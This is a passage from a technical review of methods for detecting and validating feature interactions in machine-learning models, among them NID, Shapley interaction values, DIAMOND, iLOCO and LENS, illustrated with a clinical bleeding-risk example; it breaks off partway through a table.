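Sorokina and colleagues proposed a more direct test. They train one model without restrictions and another that cannot use the interaction between two features, then compare the models' errors on new cases. If the restricted model predicts clearly worse, the two features interact.

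It is hard to forbid the interaction without also losing the features' separate effects. If a single decision tree tests kidney impairment first and may not use the drug below that point, it loses the drug's separate effect too, and its error rises even if the two don't interact. Additive Groves avoids this by adding up many trees, each trained on what the others leave unexplained. In the restricted model, no tree may use both features, but one tree can use the drug and another can use kidney impairment. At every step, the algorithm grows one tree without the first feature and one without the second, then keeps the one that predicts better on cases left out of training.

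Sorokina and colleagues count an interaction as present if the restricted model's error exceeds the free model's by more than three standard deviations, measured over repeated runs of the free model. On a synthetic function of ten features, every pair without an interaction fell below this threshold. Five strong interactions were far above it, one weak interaction was just above it, and two others went undetected.

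An analysis of house finch sightings revealed an unexpected interaction between year and location. An eye disease had been spreading across the region over the decade, so the effect of location on the number of birds changed from year to year. A hospital network could look for the same pattern in an infection that spreads between its sites.

Correlated features can hide an interaction completely. If the records contain two nearly identical kidney tests, a restricted model that may not combine the drug with the first test can combine the drug with the second and lose no accuracy. The same is true if the tests are swapped, so neither appears to interact with the drug. Sorokina and colleagues therefore remove redundant features first, although which test they keep can depend on the order in which they check the two.

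The method also needs a restricted model for every pair of features, or 465 models for 31 features. Because it trains its own models, a researcher can apply it to an existing black box only by using the black box's outputs as training data.

### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues designed Neural Interaction Detection (NID) to avoid testing sets of features one at a time. The method uses the internal structure of a feedforward network, which passes its inputs through successive layers of hidden units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the features by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units in later layers do the same with the previous layer's outputs. The network's final output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, which in a risk model is normally the log-odds.

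Tsang and colleagues prove that features can interact only if they all feed into a common hidden unit. Suppose no unit in the last hidden layer depends on all three of kidney impairment, the drug and smoking. The output is then a sum of functions that each omit at least one of the three, and by definition such a sum contains no three-way interaction.

The theorem alone doesn't narrow the search much, because nearly all weights in a trained network are at least slightly different from zero. NID therefore estimates how strongly a set of features I interacts at each first-layer unit r:

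strength = z_r × (the smallest |w_ri| among the features i in I)

Here w_ri is the weight of feature i at the unit, and z_r is the unit's influence on the output, calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products. The smallest weight is a sensible choice because a feature with zero weight cannot interact at that unit, however large the other weights are. Tsang and colleagues also tried the largest weight and four kinds of average, but using the smallest weight placed more true interactions ahead of the first false one than any of these did.

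The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights. In the version that Tsang and colleagues mostly use, each feature also has a small network of its own to absorb its main effect.
2. At each first-layer unit, sort the features by the size of their weights. Score the top two as a set, then the top three, and so on up to all of them.
3. Add up each set's scores over all units and rank the sets.
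4. Build a generalized additive model (GAM) with one small network per feature, and add the top-ranked sets one at a time. Stop when it predicts new cases as well as the full network.

The second step is called greedy because it considers only the best set of each size at each unit. With 31 features and the 140 first-layer units used in the paper's experiments, it scores at most 4,200 sets instead of more than two billion.

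### One hidden unit, worked through

A single unit can produce the interaction in the bleeding model. Suppose a network contains the unit

h = max(0, K + D + 0.1S − 1)

and adds 2h to the log-odds. For a non-smoker, h is 1 if the patient has kidney impairment and takes the drug, and 0 otherwise, so 2h equals the term 2KD. The unit's influence is 2, and NID scores two sets:

- Kidney impairment and the drug: 2 × 1 = 2
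- All three features: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

Both scores are exactly right here. The departure from additivity for kidney impairment and the drug is 2 for non-smokers and 1.8 for smokers, so smoking lowers it by 0.2.

If the constant were 0 instead of −1, the total inside the brackets could never be negative, so the unit would just add up its inputs and create no interaction. The scores would still be 2 and 0.2, because the formula doesn't include the constant. Units that never switch off are probably less common when features can also be negative, but the scores are safer to use for ranking interactions than for measuring their size. They also have no sign, so they don't show whether a combination raises or lowers the risk.

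### How well does it find interactions?

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten synthetic functions, each with ten features and 30,000 cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random interacting pair scores higher than a random pair that does not interact.

| Functions | NID with main-effect networks | NID without them | Additive Groves | Partial-dependence statistic | ANOVA |
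|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Fifth function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Sixth function | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Most of NID's lead over Additive Groves comes from the fifth function. Additive Groves did as well as NID or slightly better on five of the ten functions, so the stronger argument for NID is that it ran orders of magnitude faster. NID also worked well with many features, with an AUC of 0.984 in a test with 1,000 features and 950 interacting pairs.

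NID failed on the sixth function because of the small networks meant to capture main effects. Part of that function is √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), a three-way interaction that three separate curves can approximate quite well. The small networks learned those curves, which left little of the interaction for the main network to learn. Without the small networks, NID found the interaction easily but did worse on two other functions because it misidentified main effects as interactions. Someone with real data would not know which version to trust, but could run both to see where they disagree.

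NID also has trouble with interlinked pairs. In x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, every pair interacts but there is no three-way interaction, yet NID often reports a single set of three. If any two of three drugs were dangerous together, a doctor who read that result might wrongly think the danger arose only when a patient took all three.

Tsang and colleagues suggest that doctors could compare a risk model's interactions with those in the medical literature, but they did not test NID on clinical data. Their four real datasets concern house prices, bicycle rentals, particle physics and images of letters. For house prices, the top-ranked interaction was between longitude and latitude, and a median of two interactions recovered 99% of the network's advantage over an additive model. The particle physics data needed about 11 interactions with an average of four features each. For the letters, NID returned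 one interaction containing all 16 features, which is no easier to understand than the network. A clinical model could fall anywhere in this range, and correlated measurements would make its interactions harder to identify because they can cause NID to miss some or report false ones.

### Shapley interaction values

H-squared and NID describe a model as a whole, so neither says how much an interaction contributed to one patient's risk. Shapley interaction values do. They extend the Shapley calculation from single features to pairs, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) adapted them to models made of decision trees. As before, v(A) is the model's expected output when only the features in A are known. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) gives the formula for features i and j as

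φᵢⱼ = Σ over A ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |A|! (d − |A| − 2)! / (2(d − 1)!) ] × [ v(A ∪ {i, j}) − v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A ∪ {j}) + v(A) ]

The second bracket is the same departure from additivity as in the four-prediction check on the bleeding model. The first bracket averages it over the sets of other features that might already be known. The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally between φᵢⱼ and φⱼᵢ. A feature's main effect for that patient is its Shapley value minus its half of each joint effect.

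This separates the two models that gave identical Shapley values in the previous section. For a non-smoker with kidney impairment who takes the drug, with all features at zero as the reference, the results are:

| Contribution to the log-odds | Model with the interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney impairment alone | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The drug alone | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The two together | 2 | 0 |
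| Total | 3 | 3 |

A doctor who saw the left-hand column would know that stopping the drug removes 2.5 units, not 1.5. The same table also gives the ordinary scores; the drug's is 0.5 plus half of 2, or 1.5. A researcher can rank the interactions in the whole model by averaging the absolute size of each pair's value across many patients. One calculation can therefore supply both notions of interpretability, at least for a model whose interactions involve only pairs. This fits Enouen and Liu's description of Shapley explanations and GAMs as dual to each other.

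The price is length. With 31 features, the table for one patient has 31 main effects and 465 joint effects.

The values are also easy to misread when the reference is a population. If a fifth of patients have kidney impairment and half take the drug, the joint effect is 2(K − 0.2)(D − 0.5). A patient with kidney impairment who does not take the drug gets −0.8, and a patient with neither gets +0.2. Neither patient is exposed to the dangerous combination. The −0.8 means only that the first patient's risk is lower than expected from the average effects of kidney impairment and of not taking the drug.

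Scores that stop at pairs can also mislead when a model has learned a larger interaction. Suppose a model's output is 6KDS, so that it is 6 for a patient with all three features and 0 for everyone else. Scoring only single features and pairs gives 3 to each pair and −1 to each feature alone. The total is still 6, but a doctor could read the −1 for smoking as a sign that it protects the patient, although smoking never lowers the output. Higher-order versions also score larger sets, and when they include triples, the whole 6 goes to the triple. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) computes interactions of any chosen order exactly for tree ensembles by going through each tree once. But including triples adds 4,495 scores for a patient with 31 features.

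### Archipelago

A shorter explanation is possible if interacting features share a single score. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, developed Archipelago for this purpose. It first looks for pairs that interact, using the difference between four predictions, and joins pairs that overlap into larger groups. It checks each pair in more than one context, such as with the other features at the patient's own values and at their reference values, because an interaction may appear in only one of them. Each group I then receives

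φ(I) = f(the patient's values for I, reference values for the rest) − f(reference values for everything)

For a smoker with kidney impairment who takes the drug, the explanation has two lines, with 3 for kidney impairment and the drug together and 1 for smoking. In the additive model, the same patient would get three lines, with 1.5 for kidney impairment, 1.5 for the drug and 1 for smoking. A doctor can see from the two-line explanation which features interact, without reading a table of pairs.

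The score of 3 is the whole effect of the group, including 0.5 from each feature alone, whereas the Shapley interaction value for the same pair is 2. This difference matters when comparing two software packages. The grouping has a useful property that *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) calls set attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, each group should receive exactly what its own function contributes. None of the seven other methods that the paper compares, including SHAP, guarantees this.

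Joining overlapping pairs can also make groups too large. If the drug interacts with kidney impairment and kidney impairment interacts with age, all three end up in one group with one score, and the doctor can't tell which pair matters.

### A comparison of scores for single predictions

In August 2026, Oh compared several of these scores in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* Oh trained three kinds of model on seven synthetic functions with known interactions among eight features. In each test, Oh took as many top-scoring pairs as the function had interacting pairs and calculated the share that were correct.

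| Method | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interactions for any model (k-SII) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.09–1.8 |
| Exact Shapley interactions for trees | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | 0.01–0.26 |
| Oh's method, localized CBFI | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.15–2.1 |

When Oh averaged the scores over many cases, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function. H-squared also ranked them first for the random forest, but its share of correct pairs fell to 0.54 for boosted trees and 0.15 for the neural network. The other methods recovered the right pairs from those same models, so the errors came from H-squared rather than the models. Interactions will be harder to find in hospital records, because most of these functions had independent features and strong interactions. With five true pairs among 200 features, exact Shapley interactions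 for trees found 74% of the pairs and took 17 seconds per case.

Accuracy in finding pairs was not Oh's main concern. An interaction value can be the same for two patients whose situations are quite different. Imagine two alarms that depend on two blood tests, each abnormal in half of the comparison group. The first alarm sounds if either test is abnormal, and the patient has two abnormal results. The second sounds only if both are abnormal, and the patient has one. In the order "both known, first known, second known, neither known", the interaction values are

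1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25

0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

Treating one abnormality would not silence the first patient's alarm. The second patient's alarm is silent, but another abnormal result would set it off.

Localized CBFI therefore gives each feature a label as well as numbers. To choose the label, it compares the feature's effect on its own, its effect among the patient's other features, and the effect of those other features without it. For the non-smoker in the bleeding model, the drug adds 0.5 alone and 2.5 in context, so its label is "amplified". In the additive model, it adds 1.5 either way, so its label is "standalone". The first alarm's features are "redundant", and the second alarm's abnormal test is "gated", meaning another feature has switched it off. A feature can also be "inactive", or "reversed" if the context changes the direction of its effect.

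The labels correctly identified about three-quarters of the redundant and gated cases, which the sign and size of an interaction value alone never separated. But when Oh applied the same labelling rules to k-SII values, they were about as accurate overall, so a hospital that already computes Shapley interactions could add the labels without changing methods. Among pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values and confident labels, 45% to 57% had different labels, depending on the dataset, so the two bleeding models are not a rare exception.

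The example closest to medicine is a random forest that predicts insurance charges, trained on 80% of a dataset of 1,338 people. In this model, smoking raised predicted charges much more for people with a body mass index of at least 30. For those smokers, the other features added an average of $7,198 to the effect of smoking, while for smokers with a lower index they subtracted $8,804. The first figure comes from only seven people, and both describe the model's predictions, so they don't show how much losing weight would save.

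Oh's method explains a classifier's probabilities, so part of the interaction it reports for a risk model may come from converting log-odds to probabilities. Running it on the log-odds would remove that part.

### What shape does the interaction have?

A score for age and the drug doesn't show whether the drug's effect grows steadily with age or jumps at 75. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, recover the shape as well. Their method studies one feature at a time, such as the dose of a drug:

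1. Divide the range of doses into intervals.
2. For each patient, calculate how much the prediction changes when the dose moves from one end of the patient's interval to the other.
3. Within each interval, fit a GAM that predicts these changes from the patient's other features.

If dose did not interact with anything, the change would be nearly the same for every patient in an interval, so any further variation must come from interactions. For example, the slope of x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, which at a fixed x₁ varies only with x₂. The GAM's curve for age shows how age changes the effect of a higher dose. If that curve is the same at every dose, the interaction is linear in the dose. If it keeps its shape but changes in size, the interaction is a product of one function of age and one function of dose. Otherwise, SAILS draws a separate curve for each interval.

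In simulations with independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS correctly identified the type of every interaction. When features were correlated, it still detected interactions reliably but became worse at recognizing products. Three-way interactions also distorted the shapes. Heiß and colleagues have so far developed SAILS only for numerical outcomes and demonstrated it on electricity use. Applying it to a clinical risk would mean running it on the log-odds or the probability, an extension they leave for future work.

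### Larger sets and more features

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) describes a way to find larger interactions without scoring every set of features. The method adds features to a model in random order and records how much each one reduces the error. If two features are useful only together, most of the improvement comes when the second is added, whereas if they carry the same information, most of it comes with the first. The resulting L-score ranges from −1 for features that are useful only together to +1 for features that carry the same information.

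For a product of three features, each pair had an L-score of about −0.7, and the error fell substantially only when the third feature was added. But three separate pairwise interactions would probably also produce three negative scores, so the scores alone may not distinguish them from a three-way interaction. The L-score also measures usefulness for prediction, which can differ from interaction, as in König and colleagues' example of homework and review sessions. Shamail and McWhite tested the method only on small synthetic datasets.

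Other recent work deals with far more inputs than a clinical risk model has. A document of 256 words contains 32,640 pairs of words, and each run of a large language model is expensive. *SPEX* (2025) treats every word as a switch that is either on (+1) or off (−1), and writes the model's output as a sum of products of switches, known as a Fourier transform. With k, d and s as the switches for the smoker's three features, the bleeding formula becomes

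log-odds = −1.5 + 0.75k + 0.75d + 0.5s + 0.5kd

Only five of the eight possible terms appear. If a large model is similarly sparse, an algorithm can find the important terms by running it a limited number of times with different words hidden. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that about 200 terms were often enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on sentiment classification and image captioning. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the trees' interactions exactly, but these only approximate the interactions in the original model.

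*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) finds pixels that interact in an image classifier by using second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one pixel changes as another varies. It then merges the pixels into regions. The derivatives require extra computation. The tests used everyday photographs and pictures of birds, not medical scans.

### Access and computing cost

| Method | What the user needs | What the user gets | Main computing cost |
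|---|---|---|---|
| H-squared | The model's predictions | One number per pair for the whole model | Up to N² predictions per pair for N patients |
| Additive Groves | Training data | One number for each set tested | A new restricted model for each set |
| NID | The weights of a feedforward network | A ranking of sets of any size | Training the network and the GAM; the ranking itself is quick |
| Shapley interaction values | Predictions, or the structure of the trees | A signed number per pair for each patient | Grows with the number of pairs; fastest for trees |
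| Archipelago | Predictions | A few groups with scores for each patient | About 500 predictions per context for 31 features |
| SAILS | Predictions and patient records | The shape of each interaction with one chosen feature | Two predictions per patient, plus a GAM for each interval |
| Random sequential additions | A way to measure error with any subset of features | A score from −1 to +1 per pair | All n! orders of n features, or a sample whose cost grows in proportion to n |

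Exact Shapley interactions for trees also take longer to compute as features are added, because the standard algorithm repeats its calculation for each feature. *GPUTreeShap* reorganizes the calculation so that the running time depends instead on the depth of the trees, which is usually much smaller than the number of features.

A hospital that buys a risk model may receive only its predictions, in which case it cannot apply NID to the model itself. It could train its own network to imitate the predictions and apply NID to that network, but it would then have to check that the network had not learned interactions that the original model lacks.

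## Which recovered interactions are real?

In a model with 50 features, the scores in the last section can rank all 1,225 pairs even when no features interact, because a flexible model also fits noise. A researcher may choose to report the top ten, but the ranking doesn't show how many of those pairs would reappear in a model trained on other patients.

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with single features. Scientists often fit a model, rank its features and report the top ones as discoveries, with no statistical guarantee. A poor model may also rely on a feature unrelated to the outcome, and a correct explanation of that model would flag the feature as important.

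Following up false leads is expensive. In UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*, the biomedical engineer Yang Lu says that biologists can usually afford to test only about ten gene interactions in the laboratory, not 100 or 1,000.

### How H-squared can reverse the order

Gao and Sun show that ranking pairs by H-squared can place a trivial interaction above an important one, because the divisor includes the pair's main effects. Suppose the true outcome is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fitted model adds a spurious term, 0.01x₃x₄. For the true pair, the interaction has a variance of 1 and the main effects have a variance of 100, so H-squared is 1/101. The spurious pair has no main effects, so its H-squared is 1, however small the term is.

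They compared the two scores on boosted trees fitted to twelve functions with known interactions. On average, the 15 pairs with the highest H-squared included 48% of the true pairs. When they ranked pairs by H-squared's numerator alone, the top 15 included 88%, close to the 87% for Shapley interactions for trees. Most of the false pairs in H-squared's top 15 joined two irrelevant features.

In a clinical model, H-squared would therefore tend to understate interactions between features with strong main effects, such as age and kidney function. Friedman and Popescu also suggested dividing by the variation of the whole model, which avoids these reversals because the divisor is the same for every pair.

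### Testing many pairs at once

Even a good ranking needs a cutoff. A p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the pair did not interact. Researchers often accept a finding when the p-value is below 0.05, which means a false alarm in about one of every 20 tests of pairs that do not interact. If none of the 1,225 pairs interacted, about 61 would still pass.

The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m and keeps the first k pairs. Here q is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate. With 1,225 pairs and q = 0.05, the procedure keeps exactly three pairs only if the third p-value is at most 0.00012.

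This procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent, which is hard to guarantee when they all come from the same model. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence but divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 1,225 pairs that sum is about 7.7, so the limit for three pairs falls to 0.000016.

Valid p-values that small are hard to obtain. One can simulate outcomes without interactions, retrain the model many times and count how often a pair scores as high as it did in the real data. After B retrainings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three of 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 retrainings, or five days on their graphics processor. SAILS, the method for recovering an interaction's shape, instead calculates p-values with a formula designed for noisy measurements. A model's outputs contain no such noise,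 so Heiß and colleagues call their p-values a heuristic.

### Knockoff features: DIAMOND

DIAMOND avoids p-values by adding fake features and counting how often they appear in high-scoring pairs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, describe the method, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. It has five steps:

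1. Create a knockoff of every feature. Knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they add no information about the outcome.
2. Train a model on the real features and the knockoffs together, so 31 features become 62.
3. Score every pair with an existing interaction measure.
4. Predict each pair's score from the importance of its two features separately, and keep only the part that this prediction leaves unexplained.
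5. Lower the cutoff as far as possible while the estimated false discovery rate stays within the chosen limit.

The fourth step, which Chen and colleagues call distillation, is necessary because many interaction measures give high scores to pairs of important features that don't interact. Knockoffs have no importance, so their pairs would score too low for a fair comparison. In simulations, the method failed to control false discoveries without this step.

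The estimate in the last step is

false discovery rate ≈ (pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 × pairs of two knockoffs) / pairs of two real features

counting only pairs above the cutoff. Suppose 20 real pairs pass, along with six pairs that contain a knockoff, one of which contains two. The estimate is (6 − 2)/20, or 20%. The subtraction is needed because a false pair of two irrelevant features has three knockoff versions, while a false pair with one relevant feature has only one. A simple count of knockoff pairs would therefore be too high.

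DIAMOND needs only one trained model, but creating good knockoffs requires a model of how all the features vary together. Tansey and colleagues list further drawbacks of knockoffs in general: the extra features may affect the model's accuracy, every new prediction needs new knockoffs, and researchers have to plan for knockoffs before training. Because of this last drawback, a hospital could not use DIAMOND to check a risk model it already owns.

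### DIAMOND on biomedical data

Chen and colleagues applied DIAMOND to three biomedical datasets. The smallest covered 442 people with diabetes, with ten measurements each and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. For three kinds of model, the top interaction was between body mass index and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. For a transformer, a kind of neural network, DIAMOND instead found interactions between blood pressure and HDL cholesterol, and between age and sex.

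The literature they cite for the first pair only weakly supports an interaction. It links high body mass index and high triglycerides to diabetes risk, which could reflect two separate effects, and one of the three cited papers is about osteoporosis.

The second dataset provided a better check because biologists already knew some of the interactions. It described 7,809 stretches of fruit fly DNA by 36 features, mostly showing which regulatory proteins bind there, and recorded whether each stretch switches on genes in the embryo. For all but one model, three to five of DIAMOND's top five pairs were on a list of well-established physical interactions. For the remaining model, a newer kind of neural network called a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, DIAMOND gave nearly every pair the same false discovery rate and so couldn't separate them. Two methods based on shuffling the data had no known interactions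 in their top five.

The third dataset is the closest to what a clinical risk model would use. It contained 35 measurements from 14,407 people in the United States, taken between 1971 and 1974, with deaths recorded up to 1992. Chen and colleagues found direct support in the literature for three of the top ten interactions. One was between sex and the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation that predicts death less strongly in one sex than in the other. Another was between creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, two kidney tests that tend to rise together, so this interaction may partly reflect a nonlinear effect of kidney function.

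The DIAMOND paper explains some of the remaining pairs through a third factor. For example, blood urea nitrogen indicates kidney disease, and abnormal potassium raises the risk of death in people with kidney disease. This explanation is plausible, but similar reasoning could probably connect most pairs of blood tests. The paper acknowledges that DIAMOND cannot distinguish direct interactions from those that arise through a third feature.

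### Leaving features out: iLOCO

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure how much worse a model predicts when it has to do without certain features. For features j and k, the method works as follows:

1. Train four models: one with all the features, one without j, one without k and one without both.
2. Measure each model's error on patients left out of training.
3. Calculate the rise in error without j (Δⱼ), without k (Δₖ) and without both (Δⱼₖ).
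4. Calculate iLOCO = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ.
5. Repeat the calculation for each left-out patient, and use the variation between patients to put a confidence interval around the average. If the whole interval is above zero, count the pair as an interaction.

In the bleeding model, suppose again that a fifth of patients have kidney impairment and half take the drug, independently. If we measure error as the squared difference in log-odds, leaving out kidney impairment adds 0.52 to the error, leaving out the drug adds 0.36, and leaving out both adds 0.72. The score is 0.52 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.16, which is the variance due to the interaction. Leaving out either feature also removes the interaction, so the first two numbers together count it twice, and the third counts it once.

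Correlation, by contrast, lowers the score. If two kidney tests are nearly identical, leaving out either one barely worsens the model's predictions, but leaving out both worsens them a lot, so the score is negative. Little and colleagues present this as a useful way to find important features that are correlated. But correlated features can also interact. In König and colleagues' correlated example, the score would be exactly zero, although the interaction accounts for 26% of the variance.

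The confidence intervals require few assumptions about the data beyond independent patients and errors that are not too extreme. The main drawback is retraining, since scoring every pair of 50 features takes 1,276 models. A faster version trains thousands of small models, each on a random sample of patients and features, and averages those trained without the omitted features. It took about three minutes for 10,000 cases and 500 features, but it only works for models built this way, so it can't test an existing black-box model.

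Each interval also covers only one pair. If none of 1,225 pairs interacted, about 5% of the 90% intervals that Little and colleagues use, or about 61, would still lie wholly above zero. Their two case studies use car ratings and cocktail recipes. One of the top interactions for cars is between "four doors" and "five or more doors", although no car can have both. Similar pairs could appear in hospital data, which often splits categories such as blood group into yes-or-no features.

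### A second model on separate data: LENS

Gao and Sun designed LENS to keep an interaction only if a second model learns it from different data. The procedure is:

1. Split the records into three parts. Train a discovery model on the first part and a confirmation model on the second, using the same algorithm.
2. For each pair, make a table of the discovery model's average prediction at each combination of the two features' values. Subtract the row and column averages so that only the interaction remains.
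3. Rank the pairs by the size of the values in these tables.
4. Use the third part of the records to make the same tables for the confirmation model, and calculate how much of each discovery pattern they reproduce.
5. Test whether the reproduced interaction is large enough to matter, with one Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs.

The replication ratio in the fourth step is

θ = ⟨r_D, r_C⟩ / ⟨r_D, r_D⟩

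where r_D and r_C are the discovery and confirmation tables, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two tables cell by cell and averaging. For two yes-or-no features, θ is simply the ratio of the two joint terms. If the discovery model has learned a joint term of 2 for kidney impairment and the drug, and the confirmation model has learned 1.6, θ is 0.8. If the second model has learned −0.5, θ is −0.25.

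Two models can agree closely on an interaction that hardly affects any prediction, so a high ratio isn't enough. LENS also requires the reproduced part to exceed a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model, a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs, and 2% of the spread of the model's predictions. Removing the 2% floor, either alone or along with the condition before it, lets many trivial pairs pass. On artificial data with 50 features and no interactions, a neural network version without the 2% floor kept an average of 403 pairs.

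LENS doesn't require a model of how the features vary together, and it trains two models regardless of the number of features. However, each model is trained on only a third of the data, which would be about 147 of the 442 people in DIAMOND's diabetes dataset.

### An insurance example

Gao and Sun's real datasets are not clinical. The largest has 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, which form 36 pairs. In the first random split, the strongest interaction in the discovery model was between a car's age and its brand. The confirmation model reproduced 78% of that interaction, and LENS kept it. The interaction between a car's age and its region ranked fifth, but the confirmation model reproduced only 3% of it, and LENS rejected it.

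In the records, the first interaction came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. For the interaction between car age and region, each model had adjusted the risk of new cars separately in each region, often from only a few hundred to a few thousand cars, and the two models' adjustments mostly disagreed. A clinical model could likewise adjust the risk for patients on a rarely used drug separately for each hospital, from only a few patients in each.

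LENS kept an average of 12 of the 36 pairs over five splits. Adding those 12 to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. The lists were less stable when interactions were weak. On 10,459 credit applications, LENS kept an average of two of the 253 pairs, and the lists from different splits hardly overlapped.

### How the three methods compare

Gao and Sun tested LENS and DIAMOND on ten functions from the tests of Neural Interaction Detection, which DIAMOND's designers had also used. An interaction counts as material here if it moves predictions by at least 2% of their spread. With boosted trees, LENS found 91% of the material interactions and returned no false pairs. DIAMOND found 45%, and 7% of the pairs it returned were false.

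The 2% threshold is the same as LENS's own floor, which favours LENS. But LENS still found more when all true pairs were counted, however weak (62%, against 31% for DIAMOND).

They also ran all three methods on artificial data with 50 features. In the test with correlated features, only one pair truly interacted, but each feature in that pair had a noisy copy.

| Method | No interactions: runs that reported any | Three interactions: found / false share of list | One interaction with correlated copies: found / false share of list |
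|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 67% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 3% |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 90% | 93% / 18% | 55% / 35% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 93% / 14% | 20% / 12% |
| iLOCO with retraining | 45% | 100% / 98% | 85% / 99% |
| iLOCO with small models | 100% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |

The first column is the most worrying for DIAMOND, because DIAMOND's target false discovery rate was 20%. Nearly all the false pairs from its boosted trees joined two features with main effects. The model had represented a little of those curved main effects as an interaction between the two features. Knockoffs have no effects, so they couldn't produce a similar pattern for comparison.

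iLOCO's long lists have another cause. Four separately trained models differ slightly even when a pair is irrelevant, and the test counts those differences as an interaction. This doesn't contradict the good results that Little and colleagues report, since they mostly checked whether the true pair scored highest, not how many false pairs passed the test.

Speed is a weaker reason to choose between them. With 50 features, DIAMOND took about a minute and a half, the faster version of iLOCO just over two minutes, LENS four minutes, and iLOCO with retraining half an hour. LENS has the strongest results here, but its designers ran the comparison. Every artificial dataset also had between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, which is more than many hospital datasets have.

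### Reproducible for the wrong reasons

Training the two models on separate data cancels out errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Suppose the drug and kidney impairment each add 1.5 to the log-odds, with no interaction. A small decision tree that splits on the drug only among patients with kidney impairment would give the drug an effect of 1.5 in those patients and zero in everyone else. If the algorithm builds the same tree from each sample, the false interaction replicates perfectly and is too large for the 2% floor to remove.

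Gao and Sun suggest that using a different algorithm for the confirmation model would remove some shared errors. They have not tested this, and a different algorithm might also discard true interactions that only one of the algorithms can represent.

Correlated features cause a similar problem. In the test with noisy copies, LENS with boosted trees found the true pair in every run but almost always added two pairs that contained a copy. These false interactions were about a seventh as strong as the true one, and both models had learned them. LENS could therefore also confirm an interaction between the drug and anaemia that a model may learn instead of the one between the drug and kidney impairment.

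Medical care can also create an interaction that replicates. Suppose doctors closely watch patients with kidney impairment who take the drug, and stop the drug at the first sign of bleeding. The records might then show that the drug adds less risk for these patients than for others. Both models would learn this, just as models of pneumonia deaths would learn that patients with asthma are at lower risk. A doctor who concluded that the drug was safe for patients with kidney impairment might stop the monitoring that protected them. Training the confirmation model on another hospital's records would reveal the problem only if doctors there monitored such patients differently.

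## Can one transparent model answer both questions?

If doctors could read a whole risk model, they might notice that it treats a dangerous combination of conditions as safe. A readable model could also answer both the doctor's question and the researcher's, since it shows what each feature contributes and which terms combine two features. Researchers can train such a model directly on patients' records, or train a black box and then fit a readable formula to its predictions.

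### A sum of curves and pair terms

The GA2M, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, is readable by design. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied it to two hospital datasets. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and g is the link function, which for a risk model gives the log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve that a person can plot. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map, a grid whose colours show how much each combination of two values adds to the log-odds.

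Caruana and colleagues fit the model in four steps:

1. Fit the single-feature curves. They build each curve from many small decision trees, so it can take almost any shape, including sudden jumps.
2. Rank all pairs of features by how well they explain the errors that the curves leave.
3. Add the top k pairs, choosing k by cross-validation, which means testing the model on patients left out of training.
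4. Shift every term so that it averages zero over the training patients. The constant then gives the baseline risk.

The last step doesn't determine how much of an effect belongs to a pair term and how much to the two curves. Before anyone interprets the pair terms and the curves separately, the pair terms still need the row and column correction that Lengerich and colleagues introduced.

The bleeding model is easy to write in this form. One patient in the earlier example population is a non-smoker with kidney impairment who takes the drug.

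| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
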